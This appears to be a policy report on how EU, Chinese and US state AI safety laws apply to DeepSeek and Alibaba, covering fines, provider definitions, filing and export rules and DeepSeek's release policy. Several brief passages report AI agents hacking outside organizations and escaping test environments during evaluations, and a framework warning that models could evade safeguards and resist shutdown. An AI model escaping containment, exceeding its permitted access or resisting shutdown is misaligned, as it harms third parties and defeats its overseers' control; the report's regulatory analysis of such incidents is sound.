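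The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Outsiders can study a dangerous model if it is released openly, but they can also remove its safeguards. According to the recitals, safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release, which is one reason the Commission wants notice before training ends.

| Duty | Open model below the threshold, not designated | Open model with systemic risk |
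|---|---|---|
| Technical documents and information for companies building on it | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Exempt | Required |
| Notification, evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, security | Not required | Required |

### Who signed the Code of Practice?

Article 55 is only a few lines long, so companies needed to know what would satisfy it. Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models and calls for them to write a risk framework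 and send the AI Office a report on each model. The chapter also sets deadlines for initial incident reports, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses has the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Microsoft and several small European firms.

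| Company | Position on the code |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not on the list |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent are not on the list of signatories either. DeepSeek and Alibaba may never have replied, so their absence is weaker evidence of opposition than Meta's refusal.

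### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission. This later deadline covers DeepSeek's V3 and the Qwen3 models of spring 2025, but not V4-Pro, which was released in 2026.

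The AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. But it prefers to try informal talks with the provider first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission about its provider, and a scientific panel can alert the AI Office to models it should examine.

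The first formal information requests went out in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, a Saturday. August 24 seems more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. Developers of some of the most advanced models got questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. More than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined the informal talks got questions about copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the recipients included Chinese companies, though the Commission has named none. If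 so, a developer of open models is more likely to have got the questions about training data, because the open-source exemption does not cover the training summary.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Commission had requested information from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, after their agents hacked outside organizations during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. On November 6 the AI Office asked both companies how many such incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI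 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

She also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, which overstates the text. Article 55 does not mention outsiders, and a recital allows "internal or independent external testing". OpenAI and Anthropic made a clearer commitment by signing the code's safety chapter, which generally calls for outside evaluators.

The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine against either company.

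Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers an accident during testing, and lawyers disagree on this, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The companies can point to a recital that excludes models used only for research and development before release. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its use, and that under the same recital, systemic-risk models should be subject to the relevant duties at all times. The Commission's case looks stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened. If the model was unreleased, a court would have to decide how the duty to assess development risks fits with the research exclusion, and the wording supports either side.

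### How large could a fine be?

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. For a company with $300 million in turnover, 3% would be $9 million, so the €15 million figure applies instead. That is about $17 million at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, or nearly 6% of turnover. The fixed amount applies to every company with less than €500 million in turnover, so the maximum is a larger share of turnover for these companies than for larger ones. The Commission can impose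 less than the maximum.

The maximum fine depends on a developer's revenue in the preceding year, so timing matters unusually much for Anthropic. A fine in December 2026 could be at most about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue. A fine in 2027 could exceed $997 million, based on its much higher 2026 revenue.

### A DeepSeek or Qwen model in European hands

The earlier estimate puts V4-Pro's total training compute very close to the European threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek knows the actual figure, and the AI Office can ask for it. If the total exceeds the threshold, DeepSeek must notify the Commission, appoint a representative and meet all the duties in Article 55. If it does not, and the license qualifies for the open-source exemption, DeepSeek needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. Under a recital, the exemption would not cover AI components offered for a price, so DeepSeek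 might lose it by selling API access to the same model. The largest open Qwen3 model is less than halfway to the threshold, so the Commission could impose further duties on its developer only by designating the model.

Suppose a software company in Lyon downloads DeepSeek's V4-Pro and runs it unchanged on its own servers as part of a product for accountants. DeepSeek is still the provider of the model, while the company is the provider of an AI system built on it. The Act has separate rules for AI systems.

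Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may distribute or use its model, a company that nevertheless builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider in place of the developer. Tencent has excluded the EU in the licenses of several Hunyuan models, so a European company that ignored such a license could break the license and also take on Tencent's duties under the Act.

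Fine-tuning usually does not make a company a provider either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it does so only in exceptional cases. Under the guidelines, the question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, they suggest checking whether it used more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a third is about 3.2 × 10^24, which would cost about $2.3 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If Alder uses 1% of the original compute to teach the model French tax law, it stays far below that threshold.

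If Alder uses 4 × 10^24 operations, it becomes the provider of the modified model. That brings the total to about 1.4 × 10^25, so the model is also presumed to have systemic risk. Alder's basic documentation can cover only what it changed, but it would have to evaluate the risks of the modified model.

If Alder used an intermediate amount of compute, 10^24 operations, it would be unclear who was responsible for the modified model. The total would be 1.07 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold, but Alder would have used only about a tenth of the original compute. It would not be a provider under the one-third test, and DeepSeek never made or released the modified version. The test is only indicative, so the AI Office could still hold Alder responsible if the model had become much more capable, but a small company would have trouble predicting that decision.

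If one company publishes a model after 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, both would be providers of systemic-risk models in Europe, because the addition is 37.5% of the original and so meets the one-third test. The same case is unclear in California.

Enforcement is harder against DeepSeek. The Commission can order it to withdraw a model, but copies on European servers will keep working. Collecting a fine would require DeepSeek to pay willingly or to have assets in Europe that the authorities can seize. Alibaba has more to lose because it runs shopping and cloud businesses in Europe. If the Commission could count the whole group's revenue of about $137 billion, the maximum fine would be about $4.1 billion.

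### Italy and Germany against DeepSeek's app

European authorities used data protection law against DeepSeek long before the Commission could enforce its AI rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU and limits what they may do with personal data. On January 30, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

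In June 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She said it sent German users' data to China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. She had asked DeepSeek to fix the problem or withdraw the app before turning to the two American companies, which she could reach more easily.

Both cases concerned where an app sends personal information, so neither authority needed to know how much compute DeepSeek had used or what its model could do. This focus also limits what the cases can achieve. A German company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a server in Frankfurt sends nothing to China, so Kamp's objection no longer applies. But if the model can help someone plan a cyberattack, it can still do so when run in Frankfurt.

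## What rules do DeepSeek and Alibaba face in China?

China's AI rules apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba because they offer chatbots to the public on the mainland, regardless of their training compute or revenue. The companies must test each service, file it with the internet regulator and label its output. Most of the testing is for political and other forbidden content. Unlike California's rules, the main Chinese rules in force don't require them to publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risk. In October 2026 the government also moved to control how advanced models leave the country, though most of the measures are still in draft.

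| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | When it applies | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 15, 2023 | A company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China | Forbidden content, training data, privacy |
| National standard on generative AI security | Recommended standard since November 1, 2025 | Same | Content tests |
| Labeling measures | In force since September 1, 2025 | An online service creates or spreads AI content | Deception and rumors |
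| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 1, 2026 | A company runs a network or online service in China | Hacking, forbidden content |
| Registration of technology exports | In force since October 16, 2026 | A company transfers one of 40 newly listed technologies abroad | State security, trade secrets |
| Revised export catalogue | Draft; comments closed November 15 | Same, but with a license or a ban | Same |
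| New safety standards for developers | Announced in November, not issued | Not yet known | Security during development |

### Offering a service to the public

The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

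The Interim Measures cover almost the opposite set of companies from the American laws. If Larder, the invented supermarket chain, ran its shopping assistant in China, the Measures would apply to it despite its tiny model. They would not apply to Tern, the start-up with one of the world's best models, as long as its few hundred business customers used the model only internally.

Chinese rules clearly cover DeepSeek's chatbot. They do not cover a model that DeepSeek uses only in-house, and they mostly do not cover the weights it publishes for developers abroad. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the rules have so far mainly affected public online services inside China, while companies treated international weight releases as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals.

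A covered service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages national unity, or promotes terrorism, violence or pornography. The provider also has duties similar to those in Europe, such as using lawfully obtained training data, protecting personal information and preventing discrimination. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

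### The security assessment and the filing

A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" must also pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. The phrase is vague, but it means roughly that the service could influence what many people think or help them act together, and in practice a public chatbot qualifies. The process has four steps:

1. The company screens its training data and tests the finished service against the national standard.
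2. It sends the provincial office of the CAC its safety assessment, user agreement, data-labeling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. The provincial office tests the service and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which can test it again.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the company displays the filing number.

Companies must also file their algorithms in a separate registry within ten working days after launch. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler local registration. A total of 302 generative AI services had completed the full filing by the end of 2024.

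China's approval process for AI models used to be slower. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. He says those approvals were in effect licenses and have since become more like registration. Companies still spend many staff hours on testing, which overwhelmingly concerns political and social content.

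China's public list names each service and its provider but leaves out test results. American state laws also keep some details confidential, but in China nearly all the information goes only to the government.

### What the tests look for

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in February 2024, and the national standard of 2025 largely follows that text. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but a company that wants its filing accepted has little choice. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

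- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and terrorism
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of personal rights, such as privacy and reputation
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in specialized services, such as medical advice

Under the 2024 text, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

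A second test checks what the model refuses to answer. The company draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, so it would fail if it refused every question about politics.

Very little of this concerns the risks that American laws target. Terrorism is on the list, so a question about bombs could come up, but the standard sets no pass mark for whether a model could escape from a test environment or help experts make a new pathogen. Under the 2024 text, companies should watch for models that might deceive people or copy or modify themselves, and for the use of models to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the text includes no test for any of these.

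In September 2026, TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to Actualno. The framework is guidance, and companies do not need to show that they have followed it before releasing a model.

Even the political controls weaken once a model can be downloaded. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes two layers of control: training that aligns the model with official values, and keyword filters on the finished service. The filters run on the company's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model with its trained-in values but without the filters.

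### Labels and penalties

Under the labeling measures, AI-generated content generally needs a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label and tell users what they find. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. DeepSeek announced both kinds of label, according to Android Headlines' *DeepSeek will now label all AI*.

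DeepSeek published a document that describes its models' basic principles and training methods and warns about misuse. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* connects the publication to tighter oversight in Beijing. The document helps users understand the product, but it does not replace a report on whether a particular model can assist a cyberattack.

Lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk assessment and supervision. It gives regulators a basis for future rules but does not itself impose any obligations on developers.

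The amendment also raised fines. Regulators can now fine a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations, including some failures to stop forbidden content. That is close to California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Chinese regulators can also fine the managers responsible and suspend or close the service, which would worry Alibaba much more than the fine on the company.

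### The October export draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on the nation's most sensitive data and of agents that serve national defense or core government work.

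For other leading models, a company would need a license to export the weights or private technology such as training code. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft, finds three alternative tests:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a "world-leading" level of capability, meaning a place in the global top ten

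The compute test is the same as California's. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by October 20 was thought to have met it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Alibaba already makes two of the four Chinese models that pass the parameter test. The name of one, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. By the usual formula, a model like that would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly five times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. The parameter test therefore covers large Chinese models that the compute test misses. Alibaba has also announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

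DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters in October, but it could still need a license because it could easily meet the draft's "world-leading" test. A model meets the test if it ranks in the top ten for overall performance, a specialized skill, number of calls worldwide, training efficiency or safety. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

The Straits Times describes the tests differently. It reports that the restriction applies to models that were trained on "important data" and either have 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten, and it does not mention compute. Important data is a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If a model also had to be trained on such data, the draft would cover far fewer models than ChinaTalk suggests.

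### Moving a model or serving it online

The draft treats transferring a model differently from providing access to it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that overseas users could still reach a controlled model through a website, an app or an API, citing Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same distinction. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters had reported in July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access itself, so the October draft was milder than some companies may have feared.

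Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to use a new Alibaba model that has 2.4 trillion parameters and meets any other conditions in the final rule.

| How Alibaba supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API on servers in China | Not a controlled export |
| From Alibaba's own data center in Singapore | An export, which could qualify for an automatic license |
| By copying the weights to the bank's servers under a contract | An export that needs a license |
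| By publishing the weights for everyone | Simplified procedures, such as an automatic license |

The draft would make it easier for a company to publish a model's weights to the whole world than to give them to one bank. That makes some sense if Beijing mainly wants to protect trade secrets while keeping the influence that open models bring. The Commerce Ministry also gave preventing misuse as a reason for the controls, but the draft makes less sense for that purpose because criminals can download published models. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk points out encourages companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

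Although the list is still a draft, Chinese companies have already had to register since October 16 before exporting any of the 40 technologies on it, even if the export was under way by then. Exports include selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it abroad, and letting a foreign company take control of it. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration at the draft stage, and suggests that the ministry wants the data to decide what to license. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases.

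On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the state, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Neither company needed the registration to start operating abroad, where people were already using DeepSeek's models. The announcement does not show that officials tested the models for danger, but it suggests that registration can be quick, since the requirement was only six days old.

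In early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, announced that the agency was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. The official said China intended to build security into the development process. If the standards do that, they could apply to a model before anyone offers it as a public service, unlike the 2023 measures.

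### What the companies are holding back

Chinese developers have begun to limit what their newest models can do or who can have them. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu conducted security reviews and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

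The October draft may explain the reduced cyber abilities of the November releases, as Ding and Anderson claim, but it can't explain what Zhipu did two months before the draft appeared. Alibaba's decision is also weak evidence of caution. The company had kept some of its largest models closed before, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, and customers who can't download a model have to pay Alibaba to use it.

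The companies had reason to worry about hacking. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute but did not try to attack other companies' websites.

Unlike filtering a model's answers on a server, removing attack techniques from its training still limits the model after someone downloads the weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. An attacker with enough data and hardware can train some of the missing skills back in. Without test scores from before and after the removal, it is hard to judge how much Tencent and Moonshot removed.

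### DeepSeek's three levels

On December 3, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). These nearly match the four risks that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice singles out. DeepSeek has not signed the code, but it may have written the policy partly with EU regulators in mind, because its V4-Pro model is so close to the EU's compute threshold.

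DeepSeek assesses open-weight releases separately from its website and API. Any model it plans to publish must go through tests in all four areas without the filters that normally run on its servers, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains. This is the right way to test a model that strangers will run without those filters. The company then gives the model a level in each area:

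| Level | How the model compares with others in that area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Only after an analysis of red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | No, unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin below the red line |

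For L2 models, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages and prefer safeguards that still work after release. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable at any level, it will not go ahead.

A model's level depends on what other companies have released. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking skill, and frontier models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 60 is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot publishes a model that scores 65 a month later, DeepSeek's model moves to L1 without having changed.

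A reasonable argument for this is that a model scoring 60 gives criminals little new if they can already download one that scores 65. But if several companies each justify a model by pointing to the last release, they could raise the danger in small steps. DeepSeek says it will record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which at least acknowledges the problem, but the levels themselves depend only on how the model compares with others.

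The red lines are supposed to set a fixed limit. According to Actualno, DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgment and the emerging international discussion. It documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders cannot check how close a model came to the limit. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The company therefore decides whether its own model is safe enough to release. 刘 doubts that such self-imposed promises will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

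California also lets developers choose their own limits, but it can fine large developers for breaking their published frameworks. None of the Chinese rules described here penalizes a developer for breaking a promise like DeepSeek's.

### Strict control, weak disclosure

People who call China's AI regulation strict usually mean the filing system and the state's power over companies. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means", and infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That fits the government's broader priorities at the time. According to Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese leaders encouraged local governments to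 deploy AI faster and promised better AI laws.

Others call the system weak because the companies publish so little about safety. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies in recent years. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, about 31, according to Actualno.

The number works out to about 95 models per company, so it must include many small models and variants, and nobody would expect a full report on biological weapons for each of them. A company that tested one flagship thoroughly and then released twenty small versions would score badly. The timing of safety reports also matters. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, when millions of people had already used it.

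The 3.6% also counts only published tests, so the share of models tested may be higher. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) cited a person familiar with the matter who said DeepSeek had run internal tests for frontier risks by September 2025. It added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such findings. One anonymous source is weak evidence that the tests were any good.

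In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments included testing models for dangers and being more open about them, but the SemiAnalysis count suggests that the firms did poorly on openness. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed the month after the signing that concern about risk had grown along with the models' abilities.

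The two descriptions are compatible. Chinese regulators control what a chatbot may say about politics more tightly than any American state does, and they see test results that the public does not. The published rules require much less on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and outsiders have no record from which to judge any requests officials make in private.

DeepSeek has started to publish more information about its models. At its request, Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, assessed the August version of V4-Pro and published the results on November 25. Under the December policy, every new general-purpose model will come with a model card that summarizes its test results, including any from outside evaluators, and explains why DeepSeek decided to release it. It won't be clear how detailed these cards are until DeepSeek publishes the one for its next model.

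## Can American safety laws reach DeepSeek and Alibaba?

The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to foreign developers as well as American ones. As of early December 2026, they probably require nothing of DeepSeek or Alibaba, because neither company is known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If one of them does, a state trying to enforce its law would still need a court with jurisdiction over the company and assets from which to collect a fine. Alibaba has enough American business to make both realistic, but DeepSeek has much less. The US government has mostly acted against the two companies through bans and a blacklist, which have little to do with whether their models are dangerous.

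### What the laws say about foreign companies

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, defines a frontier developer without mentioning nationality, headquarters or where a model is trained. In *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the law firm Baker Botts notes that the law is not explicitly limited to companies based in California. The firm expects the state to apply the law to companies that sell AI products there and have "sufficient contacts with the state".

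Read literally, California's SB 53 would require a company above its revenue threshold to publish a safety framework even if the company trained its model in Hangzhou and never offered it outside China. But California courts presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside the state, so a judge would probably reject this reading.

A company that sells in California has a weaker argument against the state's rules. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. Courts examine state rules on foreign trade more closely than rules on trade between states, but a requirement to publish a document before selling a model in California would probably survive.

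New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A large developer must file the addresses of its principal place of business and any New York offices, so legislators evidently expected some of these companies to be based elsewhere. The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315 puts a similar geographical limit only on its registration requirement.

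Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three state laws cover "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world" whose models people in those states can use. Being based abroad does not exempt a developer, but the laws apply only to developers that pass the compute threshold.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would cover "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce generally means trade between the United States and other countries, so DeepSeek would meet this part of the definition by serving American customers.

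The same phrase could weaken the bill's higher tiers, because development spending counts only if the company paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce". Suppose Alibaba spent $12 billion on AI development over 36 months, $11.4 billion of it on staff, electricity and equipment inside China. Its lawyers could argue that only the other $600 million counts. That would leave Alibaba below the $1 billion threshold for the large tier, while an American company with the same budget would be in the top tier. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this, and they could fix it by deleting a few words.

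### Do Alibaba and DeepSeek meet the thresholds?

Alibaba's revenue of about $137 billion is more than 270 times the states' $500 million threshold, so only the compute threshold keeps it from being a large frontier developer. The biggest Chinese training run that Epoch AI had estimated by October used about a fifth of the required 10^26 operations. Alibaba could cross the compute threshold soon, since it plans models with up to 10 trillion parameters. A model of that size would reach the threshold with about 42 trillion training tokens if it used the same share of its parameters for each token as Alibaba's current 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3.

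California might not find out whether SB 53 covers a developer, because the law does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used, even in the transparency report. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, as happened with the earlier New York rule on AI.

DeepSeek may be below both thresholds. Its V4-Pro took about a tenth of the compute needed to qualify, and the company publishes no revenue figures. But the revenue test also counts affiliates, so if Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund's fees count too. A fund that manages $8 billion and charges 1% a year plus 20% of its gains would earn $560 million in a year when it gained 30%, which could be enough to make DeepSeek a large developer.

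Revenue matters only once a developer has crossed the compute threshold. If DeepSeek crossed it without enough revenue, it would have only the lighter duties, and none of the three states could fine it for ignoring them. The federal FRONTIER Act would allow such fines. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, state attorneys general could help enforce the Act, so California or Texas could also take DeepSeek to court under it.

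### Would an American court hear the case?

A law can cover a company even if a court has no power to hear a case against it. Under the US Constitution, a state court can hear any kind of claim against a company that is "at home" in the state, usually because it is headquartered or incorporated there. Against other companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the claim must relate to something the company deliberately did in or toward the state.

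*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) would help California. A Californian alleged that Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online shops, had put tracking software on his phone. Shopify argued that it treated California like everywhere else, but the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that he could sue there and that a company need not have singled out the state. DeepSeek could make the same argument about its chatbot but would probably lose.

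A company that only supplies its product to an intermediary is harder to sue. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a machine made in Britain injured a worker in New Jersey. The maker had sold it through an independent American distributor, and the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case. A Chinese developer whose model reaches Americans only through other companies would rely on this ruling.

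The FRONTIER Act would make it easier to establish jurisdiction over foreign developers. If no single state has jurisdiction over a foreign company, a federal court applying federal law can consider the company's contacts with the whole country, so a few thousand customers in each state could together be enough.

Alibaba would have trouble claiming that it barely does business in the United States. When it sued the Pentagon in a California court in June, it described itself as "the principal gateway to the Chinese market" for many American businesses, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). A state lawyer could quote that description against it, although filing the suit in California does not mean Alibaba has agreed to be sued there over its models.

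### Could a state collect the money?

Alibaba would probably pay a fine. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than the group's revenue in four minutes. If Alibaba refused to pay, a state could try to seize the data centers its cloud business operates in the United States, and the unpaid judgment would worry its American customers and investors far more than the fine would.

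DeepSeek has less to lose than Alibaba. An attorney general would first have to serve court papers through China's Ministry of Justice under an international treaty, which can take many months. If DeepSeek then ignored the case, the state could win by default and try to seize money that American companies owed DeepSeek, such as customers' payments held by a card processor. A Chinese court is very unlikely to help, since courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

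European regulators had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that had no office in the EU and denied that European law applied to it. Between 2022 and 2024, the privacy authorities of France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of €90.5 million for building a face-recognition database from photos on the internet. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying with the first French decision.

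A state can pressure a foreign company through the American firms that company deals with. In February 2025 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, told DeepSeek that it was violating the state's privacy law and opened an investigation. He also sent legal demands to Apple and Google for their analysis of the DeepSeek app and any documents DeepSeek had given them before they listed it. Berlin's data protection commissioner also approached Apple and Google four months later. If they remove an app, most people will not bother to install it another way.

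SB 53 does not directly give California this kind of power, since its only remedy for a missing framework is a fine. The attorney general could try to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a company to stop unlawful business practices. Nobody appears to have tested using the two laws together.

### Four ways to use a Chinese model in Buffalo

Suppose Alibaba trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2027, publishes the weights and ignores the RAISE Act. An accountant in Buffalo, New York, could use the model in four ways.

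| Route | What Alibaba owes under the RAISE Act | Could a New York court hear the case? | American company involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's app | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports and disclosure statement | Very likely | Apple or Google, with no duty under the act |
| Paid API from Alibaba | Same | Very likely | A card processor, with no duty |
| Weights on an American cloud service | Probably the same | Uncertain | The cloud company, probably with no duty |
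| Weights on the accountant's computer | Probably the same | Uncertain | Possibly the site that hosts the download, probably with no duty |

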